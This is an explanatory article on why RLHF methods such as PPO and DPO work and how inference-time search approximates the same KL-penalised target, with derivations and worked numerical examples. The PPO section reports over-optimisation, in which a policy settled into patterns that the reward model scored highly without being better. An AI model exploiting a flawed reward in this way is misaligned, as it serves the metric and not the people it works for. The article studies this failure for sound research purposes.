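# Why RLHF methods such as PPO and DPO work, and whether inference-time search can replace them

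## Preference data, reward models and the methods compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Labellers compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. A training algorithm then changes the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it produces responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a later method that learns from the same comparisons without a reward model. Inference-time search leaves the weights unchanged and uses extra computation on each question, with the reward model guiding either the choice among several candidate answers or the generation of a single answer token by token. Whether search can replace training depends on what training does to a model.

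### A language model as a distribution over responses

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A sampler draws one, appends it and repeats, until it draws the token that marks the end of the response. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens t₁ to t_T, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

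π(y|x) = π(t₁|x) × π(t₂|x, t₁) × … × π(t_T|x, t₁, …, t_{T−1})

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. The model assigns a probability to every possible response in this way, though there are too many to list. In RLHF the model is called a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule for choosing actions, and is written π. The whole response usually counts as one action, so an episode ends once the model has answered the prompt and the response has received a single score.

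Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the network to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book (Nathan Lambert, print edition July 2026) gives the example of a base model that, given a question about the capital of France, continues with questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by applying the same next-token objective to prompts paired with good responses, normally counting only the response tokens in the loss. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, which is the starting point for preference training and the model that search samples from.

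*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for going beyond imitation. Maximising the likelihood of human text does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the bad ones. Comparisons show which differences from the human text matter, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

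### Collecting preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected these pairs for InstructGPT, the model that established the standard recipe. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. The labels are noisy, since two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, and the researchers in the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another no more often than that. Labels are also only relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong.

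Another language model can supply the labels at a fraction of the price. According to the RLHF Book, academic comparisons find such synthetic preference data about as useful as human data, yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mix of the two they use. Some pairs need no judge. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, and for instruction-following, the developer can generate one response with a constraint in the prompt ("start each sentence with the letter g") and one without it. The source of the responses also matters. On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model currently in training, while offline data consists of responses recorded before training began.

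### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

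A reward model is a network that outputs the score r. Developers commonly build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer with one that produces a single number. They train it to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, which is logistic regression with the score gap as its input. If the network gives y₁ a score of 1.5 and y₂ a score of 0.5, and the labeller chose y₁, the predicted probability of that choice is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the second, each in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. A step of size one would move the scores to 1.77 and 0.23, which raises the predicted probability to 0.82 and cuts the loss to 0.19. If the labeller had chosen y₂, the loss would have been 1.31 and the same step would have moved each score by 0.73 in the opposite direction, so an unexpected label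 changes the scores more than an expected one.

With many labels, the upward and downward pushes on the gap between the two rewards balance when the model's predicted probability that y₁ is preferred matches the fraction of labellers who chose it. If 73 labellers in 100 choose y₁, the best-fitting gap is log(73/27), or almost exactly 1. In a real network, each update changes shared weights rather than two stored scores, so the model can score responses that nobody compared.

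The assumption is convenient but not quite true. Giving each response a single score forces all preferences into one consistent ranking, and real judgments need not follow one. The formula also implies that the error rate falls towards zero as the gap between scores grows, whereas people make some mistakes at a constant rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer. Even so, the reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted 72% of the choices made by the labellers whose judgments they were trained on and 70% of those made by new labellers, close to the rate at which labellers agree with each other. True reward is the quality that these scores estimate. Nobody observes it directly, and errors in the estimate become important once a method optimises hard against that estimate.

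Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to both scores in the example changes no probability and no loss. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they show that equivalent rewards predict identical preferences. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The ambiguity does not harm these methods, because equivalent rewards also lead to the same optimal policy in RLHF and rank the same response first among any set of candidates for one prompt.

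### Measuring distance and measuring success

Two quantities recur in every comparison of training with search. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model. Draw responses from the new policy, take for each the logarithm of how much likelier it has become, and average:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E over y drawn from π of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a policy drops responses that held half of the reference model's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, its divergence from the reference model is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Discarding responses adds little to the divergence, but shifting probability to responses that the reference model almost never produces adds a lot. RLHF multiplies the divergence by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the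 reward. Stiennon and colleagues included this penalty because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The usual measure of success is win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's response to another's, with ties counting half. The judge is now often a language model. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's answer, so 50% means parity with the baseline.

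Length can badly distort win rates. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Their correction fits a logistic regression with separate terms for the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then sets the length term to zero. This narrows the range to 41.9–51.6% and raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. People have some of the same bias. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the rate at which humans preferred their best model's summaries to the reference summaries dropped by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%.

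Recent tests disagree about how much LLM judges still favour longer answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that the longer of two news summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, and 57% once every summary had to meet a length budget. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, including the frontier models of April 2026, and found almost no correlation between length and verdict. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that cheap judges have a strong bias and frontier judges have none. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes one model family that is biased towards shorter answers.

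Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the test material. The audit by Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of chatbot answers and found a negligible length correlation for GPT-4o-mini. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the same model chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. Length seems to determine the verdict when the answers are equal in quality. Position has a similar effect. With length held fixed, the judges that Zarei and colleagues tested reversed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs when the two summaries swapped places, which is why careful evaluators run both orders.

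Xu and colleagues prove that collecting more comparisons between fixed answers cannot by itself correct a length bias. Such comparisons determine only apparent quality, which is the sum of real quality and the judge's preference for length. Separating the two requires an outside assumption or a few trusted labels. The same algebra applies to reward models, so a reward model trained on comparisons from judges who prefer longer answers will score length as quality.

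### Four methods

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm of classic RLHF. The model generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of the better ones. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms (2017)* introduced the clipping rule that removes the incentive for large changes to the model. PPO needs access to the weights, a reward model and constant sampling during training, but the trained model then answers without the reward model or the extra sampling. DPO adjusts the weights directly on recorded pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, as compared with the reference model. It needs access to the weights and the probabilities that both models give to the recorded responses, but no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Like PPO, it produces a changed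 model.

Best-of-n sampling and guided decoding both leave the model itself unchanged. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. It needs only samples and a reward model, so it works even when the reference model's weights and probabilities are unavailable. Guided decoding acts during generation, shifting the next-token probabilities towards continuations that are expected to score highly. It therefore needs access to those probabilities and a way to score unfinished responses.

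### From Atari to present practice

Modern RLHF was first used outside language. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots by asking people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long. They needed feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons, and their model of 1.3 billion parameters beat an imitation-trained model ten times its size. OpenAI extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022, and the results were strong enough that it used the same methods for ChatGPT later that year. DPO followed in May 2023. According to Lambert, it had little impact until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate and released the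 first influential models trained with it.

The RLHF Book divides current post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, into the stages of supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a program replaces the learned reward model and checks the outcome, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses roughly a million examples for the first stage, a million preference pairs for the second and ten thousand prompts for the third. The models in *OLMo-Detect (2026)*, a benchmark for detecting training data, were trained in the same sequence, with DPO on the preference pairs and PPO on the checkable problems.

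Reasoning models rely less on preference training. DeepSeek trained R1 first with large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and used preference reward models only in the final round, alongside more reasoning tasks. Lambert expects reinforcement learning to take a growing share of the training computation. Preference training is still used for qualities that nobody can write a checker for, such as tone, clarity and the many small choices that make one acceptable answer better than another.

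## The reweighted distribution that training and search both aim for

PPO, DPO and several kinds of search can all aim at the same distribution over responses. It is the solution to an objective that gives each policy π a value on a prompt x:

J(π) = E over y drawn from π of [r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

This is the average reward of the policy's responses minus the KL penalty. In practice, the reward is the reward model's score. Training averages this value over many prompts, but an unrestricted policy can have any distribution on each prompt, so solving the problem for any one prompt solves it for all.

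### Deriving the solution

Writing out the divergence puts everything under one expectation:

J(π) = E over y drawn from π of [r(x, y) − β log π(y|x) + β log π_ref(y|x)]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward and the reference probability combine into a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β E over y drawn from π of [log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the products π_ref exp(r/β) summed to 1. They generally do not, so let Z(x) be their sum over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, called the tilted distribution:

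π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing π_ref exp(r/β) with Z(x) π* in the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z(x) is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, and every other policy scores lower on the objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

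The argument uses no calculus. It requires only that Z(x) be finite, which an upper limit on rewards guarantees, as Dymetman notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

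Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, and DPO relies on this.

### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The best of them, C, is also the rarest.

| | Reward | Reference model | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
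| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.25 | 1.1 |

With β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to Z = 1.75, and dividing by Z gives the target distribution. The target has an expected reward of 0.81 and diverges from the reference model by 0.25 nats, so its value under the objective is 0.56, which equals log Z, as the derivation requires. The reference model has a value of 0.35. A policy that always answered C would earn a reward of 2 but diverge from the reference model by log 20, or 3.0 nats, for a value of −1.0.

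Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares the multipliers, which makes C the most likely response. At β = 0.1, C's share exceeds 99.9%. Squaring the multipliers is the same as applying them twice, so two exact rounds of optimisation at β = 1 reach the β = 0.5 target if the second round uses the first round's result as its reference model. A developer who keeps replacing the reference model therefore weakens the penalty, even if β never changes.

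### Why the penalty is there

The penalty keeps responses close to the text on which the reward model is most reliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the language there is also of reasonable quality. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that β should depend on how much the reward model can be trusted. It should be small when the reward model is accurate and robust, and larger when it is not. The penalty protects only partly against reward errors, and it can fail when very large errors are too common.

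Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward model. Maximising average reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, which is rarely desirable. Researchers have observed the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. A model that always gives the same response also gives no indication of its uncertainty, and methods that compare several samples no longer help.

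The need for a penalty is clearest when a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Without the penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same expected reward as a policy that produces every correct answer in the reference model's proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that even a tiny penalty favors the second policy. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy π* approaches that policy, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

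Those proportions may already favor a few answers. If B and C both had a reward of 1, B would stay five times as likely as C at every β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that with a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the target itself tends to concentrate its probability on a few answers.

In experiments, how much the penalty helps depends on the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six penalty strengths on a language model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the model's diversity score was 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training with β = 0.3, and the trained model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, training with the same β produced a model that solved only 20.7% within eight attempts, against 81.6%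 with a method that instead rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation: staying close to a capable model preserves useful variety but somewhat lowers training accuracy, while a weak reference model hinders learning. Some developers now drop the penalty when they train models on long chains of reasoning.

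### The limits of reweighting

The exact solution only multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability keeps zero probability. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that if all rewards lie between −B and B, the multiplier for any other response lies between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β). Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example makes B equal to 1 and leaves the target unchanged, so no response can become more than 7.4 times as likely at β = 1, or 55 times as likely at β = 0.5. C actually becomes 4.2 times as likely at β = 1 and 10.3 times as likely at β = 0.5.

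Ordinary language models give every token some probability, so responses are strictly impossible mainly when the sampler discards unlikely tokens. The bound also limits how common rare responses can become. With a multiplier of at most 55, a response that the reference model produces once in a billion attempts would appear no more than once in about 18 million under the target.

### Reaching the target with weights or with a sampler

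The derivation doesn't require changing the network's weights. A developer can train a network to approximate π*, or leave it unchanged and write a procedure whose outputs follow π*. Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it, because each can fail without the other. The reward may misrepresent what people want, or the approximation may be poor.

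The equivalence holds for any reward, including one that comes from the model itself. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) use the reference model's log-probability for a response as its reward. The target is then the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β, which can be approximated by sampling, reinforcement learning or supervised training on sampled answers. For the three responses at β = 1, this reward gives A 88%, B 11% and C less than 1%, so the average of the original rewards falls from 0.35 to 0.12. Tomihari and Sato prove that shifting probability toward likelier answers in this way raises true reward only to the extent that those answers are also better.

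Rejection sampling produces exact samples from π*. The sampler draws a response from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward any response can have. If it rejects the response, it draws again. At β = 1, the acceptance probabilities for A, B and C are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Out of 1,000 draws, the sampler accepts about 95 As, 92 Bs and 50 Cs, which matches their proportions under π*.

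Rejection sampling needs an average of 4.2 draws per accepted response at β = 1 and 10.3 at β = 0.5. These numbers match the multipliers for C because the average number of draws is the largest ratio of target probability to reference probability. In the example, the average never exceeds 20 because C makes up one draw in 20. Real prompts have no such limit, since the highest-scoring response may be extremely rare. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the ratio often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, give a general worst-case bound that is exponential in 1/β, so halving β squares the exponential factor.

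Approximations keep the computation manageable. Liu and colleagues, who used rejection sampling to create training pairs, estimated the acceptance probabilities from 64 samples per prompt because finding the true maximum takes too much computation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for such approximations by showing that a sampler that tolerates an error of ε can cap the ratio at C/ε, where C is the paper's coverage coefficient, the average ratio under the target. Madhow and colleagues trained a network to set the acceptance thresholds, and on a simple two-dimensional problem they matched rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer queries.

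Another approximation, used in *Q-Probe* (2024), draws a fixed number k of responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Its output distribution approaches π* as k grows, but a small k limits any selection rule. In the example, four draws contain no C 81% of the time, so no rule can return C more than 19% of the time, while the target at β = 1 requires 21%. With k fixed, the method becomes best-of-n as β falls to zero. Many papers also call best-of-n "rejection sampling", although its output follows a different distribution from that of true rejection sampling.

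A method can also combine training with sampling. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a small model with DPO and use it to propose tokens, which an unchanged large model helps to accept or reject. They prove that the output follows the large model's π* if the small model has exactly reached its own tilted distribution, a condition they concede is hard to verify.

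### Win rate in place of reward

Average reward is a sensible goal only if a single score can summarise people's comparisons. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) start from the comparisons and ask which evaluations of a model respect them. First, for any two fixed responses, the evaluation must rise with the probability that judges prefer the model's response. Second, it must weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only win rate against a chosen opponent meets both conditions, where "win rate" includes the average of any increasing function of the preference probability.

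RLHF is a special case because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y₀ are r(y) − r(y₀), so maximising average log-odds is the same as maximising average reward. Log-odds are one choice among many, and a developer could instead maximise the win probability itself. With the reference model as the opponent, A, B and C have win probabilities of 0.42, 0.65 and 0.82. Using these as rewards with β = 0.2 gives them target probabilities of 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20, close to the original target at β = 1.

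The two objectives give very different results when a score is extreme. If the reward model mistakenly gave C a score of 10 instead of 2, the original objective at β = 1 would multiply C's weight by about 3,000. The win-probability objective at β = 0.2 would only roughly double it, because a win probability cannot exceed 1. Win rate also remains well defined when preferences form a cycle and no set of scores fits them, although the best policy may then depend on the opponent.

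Zhang and Ranganath then tested whether the choice matters in practice. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on two conversation datasets, varying the function of the preference probability, β and the source of the preference estimates. No version was consistently best. On one dataset, standard RLHF won 70%, 64%, 69% and 55% of comparisons with the starting model as β rose from 0.001 to 1. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge that decided the comparisons should have improved the target, but the win rates were 42%, 55%, 50% and 49%. Training loss predicted win rate better than any design choice did, which suggests that the optimiser often failed to get near its target.

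### What a trained network reaches

Practical algorithms fall short of π* partly because PPO and its relatives optimise substitutes for the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, and partly because a finite network can represent only some distributions. By the identity derived above, the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), but it may differ from π* in other respects. Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original proportions of the correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. Once β drops below about 0.06, the second policy has the higher objective value. Lowering β can therefore push a limited network towards a few answers even when π* would retain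 all the correct ones.

Shared weights can also take a network beyond what reweighting would achieve. An update on one prompt changes the probabilities on others, so a habit learned where good answers are common, such as checking a calculation, can carry over to prompts where the reference model would almost never produce a correct answer. Small changes also compound over a long response. Raising the probability of every token in a 100-token answer by 10% makes the whole answer nearly 14,000 times as likely, far above the limit of 55 in the example.

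Researchers disagree about how often training does this. Tomihari and Sato cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems often beat their base models when each had a few attempts per problem, but could fall behind when each had many. One would expect this if training mainly concentrated probability on solutions the base model already had. But Tomihari and Sato also cite a different Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained for longer and beat the base models even with many attempts. Where training does raise the probability of answers that were once too rare to sample, search from the reference model cannot match it with any practical number of samples, because a reward model can only select from sampled answers.

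## How PPO moves a model towards the target

PPO starts from the reference model and raises the KL-penalised objective in small steps, estimating each step from a batch of responses the model has just generated. It never computes the target distribution or its normalising sum Z(x).

PPO uses four networks: the policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value network. The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the reward model scores finished responses. The weights of both are fixed. The value network, or critic, predicts how much reward is still to come from an unfinished response, and it trains alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation required.

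### From samples to advantages

An iteration begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates responses, and the reward model gives each finished response one score. Write y_i for the i-th token of a response and s_i for the prompt together with the tokens before y_i. Each token then receives its own reward:

R_i = −β [log π(y_i|s_i) − log π_ref(y_i|s_i)], plus the score r(x, y) if y_i is the last token

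The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so these rewards add up to r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The objective J is the average of this total over the policy's responses.

Next, the value network estimates V(s_i), the total reward still to come, at each position. The advantage of a token measures how much better things went than this estimate. One way to calculate it looks a single step ahead and compares R_i + V(s_{i+1}) with V(s_i). Another adds up all the rewards actually received from token i onwards and subtracts V(s_i). Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two with a parameter λ, where λ = 0 gives the one-step version and λ = 1 the full sum. Here is a three-token response with a reward-model score of 1.5 and β = 0.1:

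| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log π − log π_ref | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Token reward R_i | −0.02 | 0.01 | 1.46 |
| Value estimate V(s_i) | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.26 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The value estimate fell from 1.30 to 1.20 after token 2, so the one-step version (λ = 0) gives that token a negative advantage. The full sum (λ = 1) gives it a positive advantage because the response ended up scoring better than predicted. Any error in the value network biases the one-step advantage. Setting λ = 1 removes that bias but makes the advantage noisy, because it then depends on everything the policy sampled afterwards.

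### The policy gradient

The objective is a sum over all possible responses of probability times reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the gradient of the whole sum into an average that samples can estimate:

∇J(θ) = E over y drawn from π_θ of [Σ_i Â_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i|s_i)]

θ stands for the policy's weights, ∇ for the gradient with respect to them, and Â_i for the estimated advantage of token i. Moving the weights along ∇ log π_θ(y_i|s_i) makes token y_i more likely, and Â_i determines the size of the change and whether the token becomes more or less likely. (The KL part of the reward also depends on θ, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.) The formula uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so anything that returns a number can supply the reward, including a program that checks answers.

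The value estimate serves as a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. The RLHF Book shows that a baseline that depends only on the text so far leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so an equal push on every token cancels out on average. In a small batch, though, the baseline matters a great deal. Suppose responses A, B and C from the earlier example had rewards of 10, 11 and 12, which are equivalent to 0, 1 and 2 under the Bradley–Terry model. Without a baseline, every sampled response would get a strong upward push, and the policy would mostly learn to repeat whichever responses it happened to sample. Subtracting the average reward of 10.35 leaves −0.35, 0.65 and 1.65, so A becomes less likely and the other two become more likely.

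For a policy with one adjustable logit per response, the gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its advantage. At the reference model, this gives −0.245 for A, 0.163 for B and 0.083 for C. A step of size one moves A from 70% to 61%, B from 25% to 33% and C from 5% to 6%, which raises the average reward from 0.35 to 0.45. B gains more than C, even though C has a higher reward, because the reference model produces C only 5% of the time.

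The KL penalty has no effect on this first step because the policy still equals the reference model. The penalty grows as the two diverge, and it determines where the process stops. At the target for β = 1, the penalised reward r − β log(π*/π_ref) is 0.56 for all three responses, so every advantage is zero and the gradient is too.

### The clipped update

Generating text is slow, so PPO usually takes more than one gradient step on each batch. The RLHF Book gives one to four steps as common practice. After the first step, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio ρ_i = π_θ(y_i|s_i)/π_old(y_i|s_i), and it maximises the average over tokens of

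min(ρ_i Â_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_i)

The clip function raises ratios below 1 − ε to 1 − ε, lowers ratios above 1 + ε to 1 + ε, and leaves the rest unchanged. A typical ε is 0.2. The optimiser minimises the loss, which is the negative of this average.

Token 1 in the table has an advantage of 0.55, and we assume that π_old gave it a probability of 0.30. The ratio starts at 1. If the first step raises the probability to 0.33, the ratio becomes 1.1, the objective is 1.1 × 0.55 = 0.605, and the gradient still pushes the probability up. If the next step raises the probability to 0.375, the ratio becomes 1.25. The unclipped term is then 1.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.69, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66. The objective uses the smaller value, 0.66, which doesn't change if the ratio rises further, so the gradient from this token is zero.

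Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it can still correct a probability that has moved the wrong way. If updates for other tokens had lowered this token's probability from 0.3 to 0.21, the ratio would be 0.7, the unclipped term would be smaller, and its gradient would push the probability back up. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes once the ratio falls below 0.8.

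*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that takes little compute. A trust region is a limit on how far one update may move the policy. The limit resets with each batch, because the updated policy becomes the new π_old and the ratio returns to 1. Ten iterations that each raise a token's probability by 20% would therefore multiply it by 6.2. The KL penalty is always based on the policy's divergence from the original reference model, so it restrains drift over the whole run.

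### Training on the model's own mistakes

Since the policy generates its own training batch, errors appear in the batch about as often as the model makes them. If a model invents a citation in 20% of its answers to some kind of question, so will about a fifth of the sampled answers to those questions. As long as the reward model scores those answers lower, training makes invented citations rarer. As it does, later batches contain more of the remaining errors, and training shifts to those.

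Supervised fine-tuning gives no such signal, because its demonstrations seldom contain the mistakes that the model being trained tends to make. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of RLHF, attributes part of RLHF's advantage over fine-tuning alone to this exploration, in which the reward model steers the policy towards good responses that the demonstrations do not cover.

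Sampling also limits what PPO can learn. A response that the policy never draws contributes nothing to the gradient, however good it is.

### Which constraints kept training stable

Early attempts to reproduce RLHF outside the large laboratories often failed. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) examined the parts of PPO to find out why, working mainly with a seven-billion-parameter Chinese-language model. In their plain version of PPO, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The problem showed up in longer responses, a rising KL divergence from the reference model, and falling perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own text. The model had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored highly, a case of over-optimisation.

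Zheng and colleagues then added constraints and tracked the same measurements. Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread made no real difference, and changing PPO's own clipping range had little effect. Normalising and clipping the rewards or the advantages helped for a while, though the curves suggested that this only delayed the collapse. Only a penalty on KL divergence or on low entropy kept training stable for long. The entropy penalty pushes the policy to spread its probability over many tokens, but a 10% change in one threshold made runs fail, so they recommended the per-token KL penalty.

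Training failed when the policy started from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. The value network's starting weights affected only the early phase of training. The final recipe, which combined the KL penalty with several other measures, ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts testing for harmful answers, human judges preferred the resulting model 62% of the time and the supervised fine-tuned model 5%.

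These results come from one model size, and Zheng and colleagues judged many of the variants only by their training curves. They also note that Anthropic had used a much weaker KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with their 0.05, and had seen no significant effect from it. But *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) independently supports the finding about clipping. It found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time in its RLHF runs, and that removing it slightly improved performance, if it had any effect.

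Clipping made a large difference in PPO's original application, simulated robotics. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* reports an average score across seven tasks of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the contrast with language models to the starting point. The robot controllers began untrained, so a noisy update could be ruinous. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, and its policy changes slowly from one iteration to the next.

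### Doing without the value network

The value network's task is hard in RLHF because it must predict the remaining reward at every token, but the reward model gives only one score, at the end. The value network also has little to model between tokens, because the next state is always the old text plus the token the policy picked. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the whole response as a single action and return to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992. It multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the response's total reward minus a baseline, which can be as simple as a running average of past rewards.

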